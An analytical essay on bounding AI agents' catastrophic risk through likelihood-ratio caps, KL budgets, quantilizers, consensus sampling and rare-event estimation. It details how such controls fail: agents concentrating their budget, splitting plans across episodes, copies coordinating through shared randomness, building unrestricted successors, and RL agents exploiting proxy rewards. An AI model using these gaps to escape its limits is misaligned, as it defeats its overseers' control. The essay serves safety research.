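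*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition gives no guarantee across many prompts, or for a single prompt derived from a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Because the cap is relative, it also allows any response that the safe model is likely to give to the same prompt.

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to keep systems such as customer-support bots on topic when users try to trick them. It defines domain certification as a guarantee about how a model behaves outside its intended domain. The paper reports that its method, VALID, tightly bounds the probability of out-of-domain responses with little effect on refusals.

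A cap on the likelihood ratio can limit how often a company's chatbot goes off topic, whatever the prompt. The reference could be a small model trained only on text about the company's products and run without the user's prompt. A filter would reject any response whose probability under the chatbot's model is more than r times its probability under the reference. If off-topic responses have a total probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference and r is a million, the probability of an off-topic response is at most one in a million. This limit holds for every prompt because the reference doesn't depend on the prompt. But a good answer to a specific question is also unlikely under a model run without the question, so r has to be large for the chatbot to be useful.

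Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an image or a vulnerability planted in long code. They assume that at least s of several available models are safe, but nobody knows which. In each round, the algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes its probability under every model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

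Suppose two of three models are safe. A response with probabilities 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 under the three models passes 95% of the time. A response that is much more probable under the third model than under the other two, with probabilities 0.0010, 0.0012 and 0.09, passes 3.6% of the time.

In any one round, the probability of drawing and accepting a response is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, because no set of s models can have a lower average than the s lowest. Over R rounds, the probability of returning the response is at most R times the safe models' average, and the same holds for any set of responses. The algorithm therefore obeys a cap of R relative to a mixture of the safe models, even though nobody has identified them. Kalai and colleagues also show that the other models influence the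 result only through a number from 1 to R + 1, which carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. If two of three models are safe and their shared probability is at least 0.2, it fails to answer with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 12% for R = 20. If the safe models rarely agree, it almost never answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

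The paper reports a test of consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a 20-digit credit card number in every picture. A uniform mixture of the three would return a compromised image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, although with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. These figures are a best case, because both safe sources were the same model and so overlapped perfectly. The paper presents the experiment as a sanity check rather than a benchmark.

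The cap can fail if the algorithm is made to return an answer after rejecting all its candidates. One version of the algorithm in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) flips a coin in this case and returns one of the rejected candidates half the time. Suppose it runs for a single round with three models, one of which is malicious and produces only responses that the others never give. This version then returns a malicious response one time in six.

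### A cap with exceptions

An exact cap is fragile, because one response with a huge ratio violates it however rare that response is. Differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much a system reveals about any one person's data, offers a relaxed version that tolerates exceptions:

p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ

Here e^ε is the cap, and δ is the sum of the amounts by which any action probabilities exceed e^ε × β(a). In the running example, δ is 0 with a cap of 10. A cap of 5 allows b a probability of at most 0.05, but the agent takes it with probability 0.10, so δ is 0.05. With a cap of 1, δ is 0.09, which is the total variation distance. For any fixed ε, δ is an f-divergence, so by the data-processing inequality the same limit applies to outcomes.

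The δ term does not shrink with the base risk. The table compares a cap of 10 without exceptions to the same cap with δ = 0.00001.

| Base risk | Limit with no exceptions | Limit with δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1% | 1.001% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001% | 0.001001% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000000001% | 0.001% |

The exceptions hardly affect the limit for common events, but the limit for very rare events is almost entirely δ, because the agent could put all of its excess probability on a single catastrophic action, even one that the operators never take. Designers therefore have to set δ below the highest risk they would accept for the worst event they can imagine.

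Checking a small δ takes many samples. If 300,000 draws from the agent include none with a ratio above the cap, the designers can be 95% confident that such actions have a total probability below one in 100,000. Checking a δ of one in a billion would take about three billion draws. The result would hold only for the situations the designers tested.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that differs from the true objective. Human players supplied the demonstrations.

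| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and travel far |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

For each task, neural networks learned to imitate either all the demonstrations or the top fraction q ranked by proxy reward, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. For comparison, a reinforcement learning agent maximised the proxy reward, and it exploited the proxy every time. It parked on the right-hand hill in Mountain Car, leaned forward until it fell over in Hopper, and trapped the ball indefinitely in Video Pinball.

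Quantilizers achieved better true performance than the maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is true of the maximisers but mostly not of imitation.

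The pattern also doesn't match the theory. The theorem requires that the hidden part of the reward never be positive. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks that meets this condition, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Small samples may be part of the reason, since q = 0.01 leaves only about four demonstrations to imitate in Video Pinball, nine in Mountain Car and 38 in Hopper.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the cap itself. Carey notes that a network trained on a sample of demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, so the guarantees may fail. In Hopper the approximation was poor. The human players could apply a force of −1, 0 or 1 at each joint, but the networks applied the average of the forces they predicted. They could therefore apply a force of 0.3, which has an infinite likelihood ratio because no player could apply it. The best result in the paper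 came from an agent that did not obey any finite cap. A designer who wants the guarantee as well as the performance would have to enforce the cap when the agent acts, as best-of-n does, instead of training a network to imitate the selected examples.

### When high scores come with high costs

A quantilizer selects actions with high estimated utility, and these may be the ones whose utility the designers have overestimated most. If every catastrophe in the operators' behaviour scores near the top, a quantilizer causes catastrophes exactly 1/q times as often as the operators do, which is the most the limit allows. However, the limit does not restrict the agent at all if q is as small as the base risk, because the top fraction could then consist entirely of catastrophes.

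Whether a quantilizer can score well with little risk of catastrophe depends on how common harmless high-scoring actions are. In the previous section's example, a faulty objective scored a catastrophic action slightly above a harmless one. The operators took the catastrophic action once in a million times and the harmless action once in ten. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmless action almost every time and causes the catastrophe with probability 0.001%. The best-scoring agent under a KL budget of 3 nats causes it 8.6% of the time, for nearly the same average score. If the operators took the harmless action as rarely as the catastrophic one, a quantilizer with a q small enough to select these actions would cause the catastrophe about half the time.

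A more serious difficulty is Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions have large good and bad effects that cancel out. Suppose one in ten of the operators' plans does $1,000 of good, another one in ten does $1,000 of harm, and the estimated utility leaves out both effects. The operators' hidden effects then average zero. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the harmful plan first takes it every time and does $1,000 of harm. The theorem on costs still holds, because the operators' harm alone averages $100 and the quantilizer's is ten times that, the most the theorem allows. But the quantilizer never takes the beneficial plan, so nothing offsets the harm.

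Carey proves more generally that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. Carey also proves that if the harm has a maximum but the benefit does not, either exact imitation or full maximisation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. Designers who rely on a cap therefore have to limit the reference's harm without subtracting its benefits.

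### Gains that need a large factor

A cap limits improvement as well as harm. If the operators solve a research problem once in a million attempts, an agent that solves it half the time needs a cap of at least 500,000. Under that cap, a catastrophe that the operators would cause once in a million attempts could happen up to half the time. This bound is no better than the one from a KL limit that allows the same improvement. To solve the problem half the time, best-of-n would need about 693,000 draws per attempt.

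However, a cap protects much better when the reference is less likely to cause the catastrophe than to succeed. If the operators cause the catastrophe once in a billion runs, a cap of 500,000 limits the agent's risk to 0.05%, while the smallest KL budget that permits the same success rate would allow 33%. The ratio between the two risks is even larger for modest goals. Raising a success rate from 10% to 50% needs a cap of only 5, which limits a one-in-a-million catastrophe to at most five in a million, while the smallest KL budget for that improvement would allow 5.2%.

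The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. I agree for agents that must act far outside human experience, since no one can sample their best plans from human behaviour. The description is less fair for systems that need only do somewhat better than a competent person, because best-of-n already gives them an easily computed cap on the likelihood ratio.

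### Agents that build other agents

A quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the general problem that an agent decides what successor to build, but a much more intelligent successor may then have the real power. A common objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result is that building a maximiser is a very effective way to get that result.

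MIRI replies that building a maximiser is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people rarely hand their decisions to an unrestricted maximiser, a quantilizer rarely does so either, even when doing so would score highly. If the operators would launch a maximiser that causes a catastrophe once in a million runs, the cap means that a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000 runs. This limit holds without a cap on the successor's own behaviour, because everything the successor does is a consequence of the action that created it.

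The reply is weaker when the trusted people's job is to build AI systems. If one in ten operator runs ends with the launch of a powerful new system, a 0.1-quantilizer may launch one every time. The limit of ten times the base risk still holds, but the base risk must now include every catastrophe those systems might cause, perhaps years after launch. Records of what happened while the operators were at work would not include most of these catastrophes.

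## Many actions in sequence

An agent that books travel or repairs software may take thousands of actions in one run, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next. The argument for a single action still works if we treat the whole run as one large action. In reinforcement learning, a trajectory is the full record of what the agent observed and did in a run, in order. The divergence between the agent's distribution over trajectories and that of the reference limits the probability of every event in the same way as before, but this divergence usually grows with the length of the run.

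### Adding up the steps

Let h_t be everything the agent has observed and done before its action at step t. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's probability for each action given the history and the environment's probability for each new observation. As with a single action, the environment's terms cancel from the likelihood ratio:

π(trajectory) / β(trajectory) = product over t of π(a_t|h_t) / β(a_t|h_t)

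Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the agent's trajectories gives the chain rule for whole runs:

KL(trajectories) = sum over t of average KL(π(·|h_t) || β(·|h_t))

Designers can therefore add up the divergence one step at a time.

The averages must run over histories that the agent produces. Suppose the agent enters an unusual situation in 1% of runs and the operators do so in 0.01%. The agent's behavior after that adds 1,000 nats to the divergence over the rest of the run, but elsewhere the two act alike. The total divergence is about 10 nats. Designers who compared the two policies on records of the operators' work would get about 0.1 nats, because those records seldom include that situation.

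### A fatal action once in a million steps

Suppose that at every step the operators take a fatal action with probability 10⁻⁶ and the agent takes it with probability 10⁻³. The divergence per step is

0.001 × ln 1,000 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0059 nats

which looks negligible. Over 1,000 steps, however, the agent takes at least one fatal action with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and the operators do so with probability 0.1%. The table shows how the risk and the divergence grow together. Its last column is the largest risk that the total divergence allows.

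| Steps | Operators' risk | Agent's risk | Total KL in nats | Limit on agent's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.059 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.59 | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 5.9 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 86% | 11.8 | no limit |

A designer who mistook the per-step divergence of 0.0059 nats for the divergence of the whole 1,000-step run would calculate a limit of 0.6%, about a hundred times too low.

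The 90% limit in the fourth row is high because it is calculated as if the agent kept acting and adding divergence after a fatal action. If the run ends with the first fatal action, it lasts 632 steps on average, the total divergence falls to 3.74 nats, and the limit falls to 63.6%, which is very close to the true risk of 63.2%.

Keeping the risk below 1% over the 1,000 steps would require a total budget of 0.014 nats, or 0.000014 nats per step if the agent spread it evenly. Doubling the run's length would roughly double both the operators' risk and the agent's, so a designer has to set the length before choosing either budget.

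### Ratio caps multiply

The likelihood ratio of a trajectory is the product of the ratios at its steps. If each step has a cap of 1/q, the cap for a run of T steps is

(1/q)^T

A 0.1-quantilizer that quantilizes separately at each step has a cap of 10 for one step, a million for six steps and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. Choosing the best of n complete answers gives a cap of n, but choosing the best of n candidates at each of T steps gives a cap of n^T.

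Some catastrophes do reach the exponential limit. Suppose one requires six unusual actions in a row, and the operators take each of them 10% of the time when the previous ones have happened, so the base risk is one in a million. An agent can stay within a cap of 10 at each step and still take all six actions with certainty, which makes the catastrophe certain.

The number of steps matters much less when a single action is fatal. In the example with 1,000 steps, a cap of 10 would limit the fatal action's probability to 10⁻⁵ per step and the risk over the run to 1%, about ten times the operators' risk. More generally, suppose the reference would cause the catastrophe with probability at most h at any step, whatever had happened before. With a cap of r at each step, the agent's risk over T steps is at most T × r × h. The limit h must hold after every history the agent can reach, including those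 the operators would almost never produce. A small h is impossible in the six-action example because, after five unusual actions, an operator would complete the sequence with probability 10%.

To keep the ratio for a 1,000-step run to at most 10 with the same cap on every step, designers would have to set that cap at 10^(1/1000), or about 1.0023. The agent could then take any given action at most 0.23% more often than the operators do. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this because the agent makes only one choice. But an agent that has to respond to events needs plans that specify an action for each case, and it can't run a real business negotiation a hundred times and keep the best result.

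### Many copies of one agent

Divergence adds up across independent copies of an agent, just as it does across steps. A budget of 0.000014 nats keeps an agent's risk of causing a catastrophe below ten in a million when the operators' risk is one in a million. If 100,000 copies each run once and use their whole budget to make the catastrophe more likely, the probability that at least one causes it is 63%. For 100,000 operators, it would be 9.5%. The limit still holds for each copy, but for people who want the catastrophe never to happen, the relevant figure is the fleet's total of 1.4 nats.

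Copies can also coordinate. Suppose ten copies each take action b with probability 0.10, as in the running example, and the catastrophe happens only if all ten take it. The operators, who take b with probability 0.01 and choose independently, cause it with probability 10⁻²⁰. Ten independent copies cause it with probability 10⁻¹⁰. But if the copies base their choices on a shared random number, they can all take b with probability 0.10. Each copy's divergence, measured separately, is still 0.1445 nats.

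Checking each copy separately misses any coordination between them. By the chain rule, the divergence for ten copies is the first copy's divergence, plus the second's given what the first did, and so on. Once the first copy has taken b, the second is certain to take it too, and in that case the second copy's divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Averaged over what the first copy does, the total for all ten is 4.37 nats, about three times the 1.445 nats found by adding up ten separate checks. Copies of one model may coordinate without communicating, because they share the same weights and can react in the same way to the same news. Designers then have to compare the whole fleet with a whole team of operators facing that news.

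### A small average with an almost total loss

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) seems at first to contradict the claim that close actions lead to close outcomes. By Proposition 3.1 in its first version, from March 2024, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any threshold c₁ on the action divergence, however small, there is an environment and a safe policy such that some other policy stays within c₁ of the safe one and loses almost all of the reward.

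The proof uses an environment with two states. The agent begins in state 1, where waiting earns nothing. A second action earns 1 and moves the agent permanently to state 2, where it earns almost 1 or exactly 1 per step, depending on its action. The safe policy waits most of the time in state 1 but eventually moves, while the bad policy waits forever.

With c₁ = 0.01 nats and a required loss of 0.9, the safe policy moves with probability 0.995% at each step, and the bad policy's divergence from it in state 1 is ln(1/0.99005) = 0.01 nats. The construction sets the discount factor γ, the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before, at about 0.9995, so rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 2,010, steps. Over that many steps the safe policy almost certainly moves, and its average reward is at least 0.905, while the bad policy earns 0.

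Even a strict cap on the likelihood ratio at each step would permit this policy, because it always waits, and it is only 1.01 times as likely to wait as the safe policy is in the same state.

The second half of the proposition is that the optimal policy in the same environment can have an action divergence above any chosen threshold c₂. In state 2, the best action earns slightly more than the alternative, but the safe policy rarely takes it. With c₂ = 5 nats, the safe policy takes it about 0.7% of the time, so an agent that always takes it adds 5 nats per step and gains at most 0.05 in reward. A limit on average action divergence could therefore block this harmless improvement and still allow the agent to wait forever.

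### From a per-step average to an occupancy measure

The conflict with the data-processing inequality disappears once the divergence is added up over the run. Laidlaw and colleagues measure a discounted average per step:

A = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γ^t × average KL at step t

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The inequality requires a total, and a thought experiment shows its size.

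Suppose a coin flip ends the run with probability 1 − γ after each action. The run then ends at step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. The occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action, gives step t the same weight. The distribution of the run's last state and action is therefore the occupancy measure.

The run reaches step t with probability γ^t. By the chain rule, the divergence between the agent's stopped runs and the reference's is the sum over t of γ^t × average KL at step t, or A/(1 − γ). Reading off only the last state and action discards information, so the data-processing inequality gives

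KL(occupancy measures) ≤ A / (1 − γ)

In the example with two states, the per-step average A is 0.01 nats and the right-hand side is 20.1 nats. The bad policy spends all its time waiting in state 1, while the safe policy spends 4.7% of its time there, so the left-hand side is ln(1/0.047), or 3.05 nats. This is 305 times A but well within the bound.

A total of 20.1 nats is too large to protect the reward. If the harm is 1 minus the reward, the safe policy's average harm is at most 0.095, and any budget above ln(1/0.095), or 2.35 nats, allows an average harm of 1. The construction gives a total of at least 2/δ nats, where 1 − δ is the required loss, and keeps the average per action small by making the horizon longer as the threshold falls. If the designers know the discount factor before they set the threshold, the proposition no longer applies to every threshold they might choose.

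A limit on the average divergence per step must still be very small to guarantee a small loss of reward over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that two policies' average rewards differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most half that sum, which is the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality then limits the loss of reward to √(A/(2(1 − γ))), where A is the average divergence per step and γ is the discount factor. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 over a horizon of 2,010 steps, A has to stay below about 0.00001 nats.

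For a language model that only writes text, the occupancy bound is exact. The state is the text so far, each token extends it in a known way, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The last state and action of a stopped run therefore reveal the whole run. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this equality directly and add that few other environments meet its conditions. For example, an agent that searches the web gets random responses, and a robot can reach the same place by many routes.

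### When a penalty on actions fails

Theorem A.5 in the paper's 2025 version is a related result about penalties instead of hard limits. The agent maximises a proxy reward minus a penalty that increases with the discounted average of some f-divergence between its action distributions and the reference's. The proxy can have any correlation r below 1 with the true reward on the reference's behaviour. For every choice of f-divergence and penalty function, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the reference on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward.

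The proof uses an environment with four states. The proxy agrees with the true reward in the first two. In the third state the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and in the fourth the true reward is −1 and the proxy is 1. At each step in the third state, the reference policy moves to the fourth with probability 1 − γ, and the bad policy does so with twice that probability. The agent cannot return from the fourth state.

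With γ = 0.999 and r = 0.5, the reference leaves the third state once in 1,000 steps, and the bad policy leaves it twice. The discounted average KL is only 0.000032 nats, yet the bad policy's true reward is 0.083 lower than the reference's and its proxy reward is 0.083 higher. As γ approaches 1, the average divergence goes to zero but the change in reward doesn't, so the penalty eventually becomes too small to offset the gain in proxy reward.

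Dividing by 1 − γ restores it. The total divergence here is 0.032 nats, compared with 0.014 for the occupancy measures, and neither goes to zero as the horizon grows. The theorem therefore rules out penalties on a per-step average if their form is fixed before the horizon is known, but a penalty on the total can still work as the horizon grows. Laidlaw and colleagues instead recommend penalising the divergence between occupancy measures directly, which did better in their experiments.

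### Budgets for a whole episode

The simplest remedy is to set the budget for the whole episode, as Cohen and colleagues did in their experiments. The limit on any event's probability then no longer depends on the number of steps, except through the base risk. But the agent can choose when to use the budget. With 10 nats for 1,000 steps, it could copy the operators exactly for 999 steps and then take, with certainty, an action that they would take once in 22,026 times. A second limit on each step would prevent this, but it would also block a useful departure from the operators' behavior at a critical moment.

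An episode must also end when its effects end. If an agent starts a new 10-nat episode every hour but keeps its files, bank account and correspondence, a week of work is one trajectory with 168 times the budget. The agent could divide a plan that would exceed the budget of one episode among several.

Because KL divergence is an average, an agent can also spend far more than the budget on a few runs. Designers who want a limit on every run can track the likelihood ratio as the agent acts. They choose a total cap R and, before each step, limit the next ratio to R divided by the product of the ratios so far. No trajectory can then be more than R times as likely under the agent as under the reference, so

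p₁ ≤ R × p₀

for every event, however long the run. Under this rule with R = 10, an agent that pursued the catastrophe requiring six unusual actions could take the first with certainty, but would then have to act as the operators do for the other five. Its risk would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, ten times the base risk.

When the agent takes an action to which it gives a lower probability than the reference does, the running ratio falls and the agent can deviate more in later actions. A factor of 10 over a thousand decisions still leaves little room to improve on the operators, and the agent will use most of that room on the first few choices unless it plans when to use it.

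### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of quantilization for sequences of actions that avoids multiplying caps, by making an assumption about the harm. The harm is a penalty that the agent's objective omits. It is never negative and depends only on the current state, and the total penalty for a run is the discounted average over the states visited. The designers don't know which states carry a penalty, but they assume that the total averages at most η under the reference.

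The agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed result. In the worst case, all of the penalty falls on the state where the agent's share of time is the largest multiple of the reference's, so the agent maximises

average reward − η × (largest ratio of occupancy measures over all states)

This policy is called quantilal. It depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state, so the ratios at individual steps no longer matter.

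In the same two-state environment, suppose a faulty objective gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The safe policy spends 4.8% of its time in state 1. An agent that never leaves state 1 has an occupancy ratio of 21, although its likelihood ratio is only 1.01 at each step. If η is above 1/21, staying loses more than it gains in the worst case, and the quantilal policy spends the same 4.8% of its time in state 1. If η is below 1/21, it stays there forever. The policy therefore depends heavily on η, which designers have to derive from their beliefs about the harm in the reference's behaviour.

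For a known environment, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* reduces the problem to a linear program, an optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The unknowns are the share of time the agent spends in each pair of state and action, and the guaranteed result. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. The total share for each state must match how often the agent starts or arrives there, and must be zero if the reference never visits that state. For each state, another constraint caps the guaranteed result at what the agent would earn if the whole penalty fell there. The agent's probability of taking an action in a state is then that pair's share divided by the state's total.

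The linear program needs the probability of every transition between states, so quantilal control loses one of the main advantages of a likelihood constraint, which is that designers don't have to model the environment. It also makes a restrictive assumption about harm. Reading a confidential file and writing to a journalist may each be harmless, but writing to the journalist after reading the file may not be. That sequence can have its own penalty only if the state records that the agent has read the file. If harm could depend on any combination of past actions, the state would have to contain the whole history. Keeping the occupancy ratio low would then mean keeping the probability ratio of whole trajectories low, so one small factor would again have to cover all the agent's decisions together.

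### Limits on successive policy updates

Another approach limits how far the policy moves at each training update, so the reference is the agent's own previous version. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses such a limit to reduce accidents while a simulated robot learns. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the probability of failure after each action and is trained to overestimate it. The robot redraws its action up to 100 times until the estimate is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

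Each update must keep KL(old||new), averaged over the states that the old policy visits, below a limit δ. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that with high probability the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure rate the designers allow, ζ is a sampling error and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates. The last term accounts for the change in policy. In it, ε is the largest value, across all states, of the average change in the chance of failure when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

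That last term can be too large to limit a probability, which is never more than 1. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 nats, the term is 140. Reducing it to 0.01 by changing only δ would require δ to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because small changes in action accumulate into a different distribution of states, and the other arises because the robot can fail at many steps in those states.

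The chain rule can improve the first factor. If the two policies exchange roles, the occupancy bound limits the KL divergence between the old and new state distributions to δ/(1 − γ), and Pinsker's inequality then limits their total variation distance to √(δ/(2(1 − γ))). Using this in the proof would replace (1 − γ)² with (1 − γ)^1.5. The last term in the example would then be about 14, which is ten times smaller but still too large to give a useful guarantee.

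In practice, the method did much better than its bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that in five simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, its failure rates were up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe exploration methods, and its task performance was competitive.

Safety depends mostly on the safety critic, because a limit on each update does not stop gradual drift, just as a KL penalty does not when developers keep resetting its reference. Suppose each update doubles the probability of a fatal action. Ten updates raise it from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and none of them has a KL divergence above 0.00016 nats. The critic can detect this drift if it has learned to recognise the danger, but it learns from examples of failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns purely from its own experience has to fail a few times first. That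 is acceptable when a robot falls over in a simulator, but designers can't train a critic this way to recognise a catastrophe that must never happen.

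## Base risk and errors in the reference distribution

Every limit in the previous sections depends on the base risk p₀, which the running example sets at 0.0002 but which designers have to estimate in practice. If the trusted source is a team of operators, designers can count how often the operators' runs have ended in catastrophe. If the reference is a model that imitates the operators, designers can draw samples from it. But they then also need to know how accurate the imitation is, because an agent held close to an inaccurate model may act very differently from the operators.

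### What a clean record shows

Suppose the operators have completed n runs without a catastrophe. If each run carries a risk p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest base risk that the record leaves plausible. The solution is close to ln 20 divided by n, so at 95% confidence

p₀ ≤ 3/n

In the running example, the operators cause a catastrophe in one of every 5,000 runs on average, so they have a 37% chance of completing 5,000 runs without one. That clean record would support an upper bound of 0.06% on the base risk, which is three times the true figure. The table shows what longer records imply for the agent.

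| Clean runs | Highest plausible base risk | Limit with a ratio cap of 10 | Limit with a KL budget of 0.1445 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 1.5% |

A record ten thousand times longer lowers the limit by the same factor under a cap on the likelihood ratio, but by a factor of less than five under a KL budget. Careful measurement of a rare risk therefore helps designers much more if they use a cap.

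Establishing a base risk of one in a million is also slow, because it takes three million clean runs, or about twelve years of work for 100 operators who each complete ten runs per working day. The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble those the agent will face. Runs from a single quiet year share the same staff, software and market conditions, so 10,000 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent runs. For a situation that has never arisen, n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

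### Estimating rarer probabilities

Sampling a model is much cheaper than employing operators, but the same arithmetic applies. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) write in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a reliable estimate of a probability near 10⁻⁵ can take about a million direct samples. Several research groups have looked for methods that need fewer. These methods estimate how often a model produces an output that an automatic test flags, so they cover only the part of the base risk that such a test can detect. They do not estimate what the output then causes in the world.

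Most of the methods use importance sampling, which draws samples from a second distribution that produces the event more often and corrects for the difference. In the running example, designers could estimate the operators' risk by sampling from the agent, which takes action b ten times as often. They would see ten times as many catastrophes and count each as 0.1, the operators' probability for b divided by the agent's. The average would still be 0.0002, but they would need only about a tenth as many samples for the same precision.

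In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with a different approach on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token first on eight kinds of random input. They used 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each method to run the model only 65,536 times.

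The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and uses it to calculate the event's probability. The better of its two versions splits the activity from each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent, so 65,536 samples yield 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than direct sampling.

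However, importance sampling works only if it finds examples of the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random. A catastrophe with a very specific trigger could be equally hard to find, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't need an example.

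Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and added a method that breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, nine steps with a probability of 10% each give a probability of 10⁻⁹. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned exactly zero, while the recombination method overestimated. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It ranked first in most comparisons when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the recombination method ranked above it when underestimates counted much more.

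Underestimating p₀ is the dangerous error for a likelihood constraint, since an overestimate gives a limit that is still valid, though loose. If p₀ is estimated as zero, multiplying it by any cap on the likelihood ratio gives a limit of zero, which suggests that the catastrophe is impossible.

The Alignment Research Center has since developed a method that needs no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximates how each layer of the network transforms it. The method's advantage over sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. So far it applies to simple networks with random weights, which have much less structure than a trained language model.

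The experiments with small transformers use random inputs and a model that always gives its top answer. A designer may instead want to know the risk for one particular request when the model's answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

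Angell and colleagues estimate such risks by importance sampling with a deliberately less safe version of the same model. They report that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one request is weak evidence that the probability is low for a similar one.

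Importance sampling can also fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if the second distribution rarely produces some of the outputs that lead to the event, the estimate can be far too low even when it is based on many examples of the event. Those examples may all show the same kind of failure.

Liu and colleagues' method doesn't need a second distribution. It generates many answers in parallel and gives each a weight, its share of the total probability. At intervals, it groups unfinished answers that look about equally likely to lead to the event. It then copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. The total weight of the finished answers that show the event is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, whatever the grouping rule.

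An unbiased estimate can still be far too low most of the time. For example, if the true probability is about 10⁻⁶, a method that returns 10⁻⁹ in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 10⁻³ in the other is unbiased. Designers need an upper limit on p₀, and they can't get one from a single low estimate without knowing how much the estimates vary.

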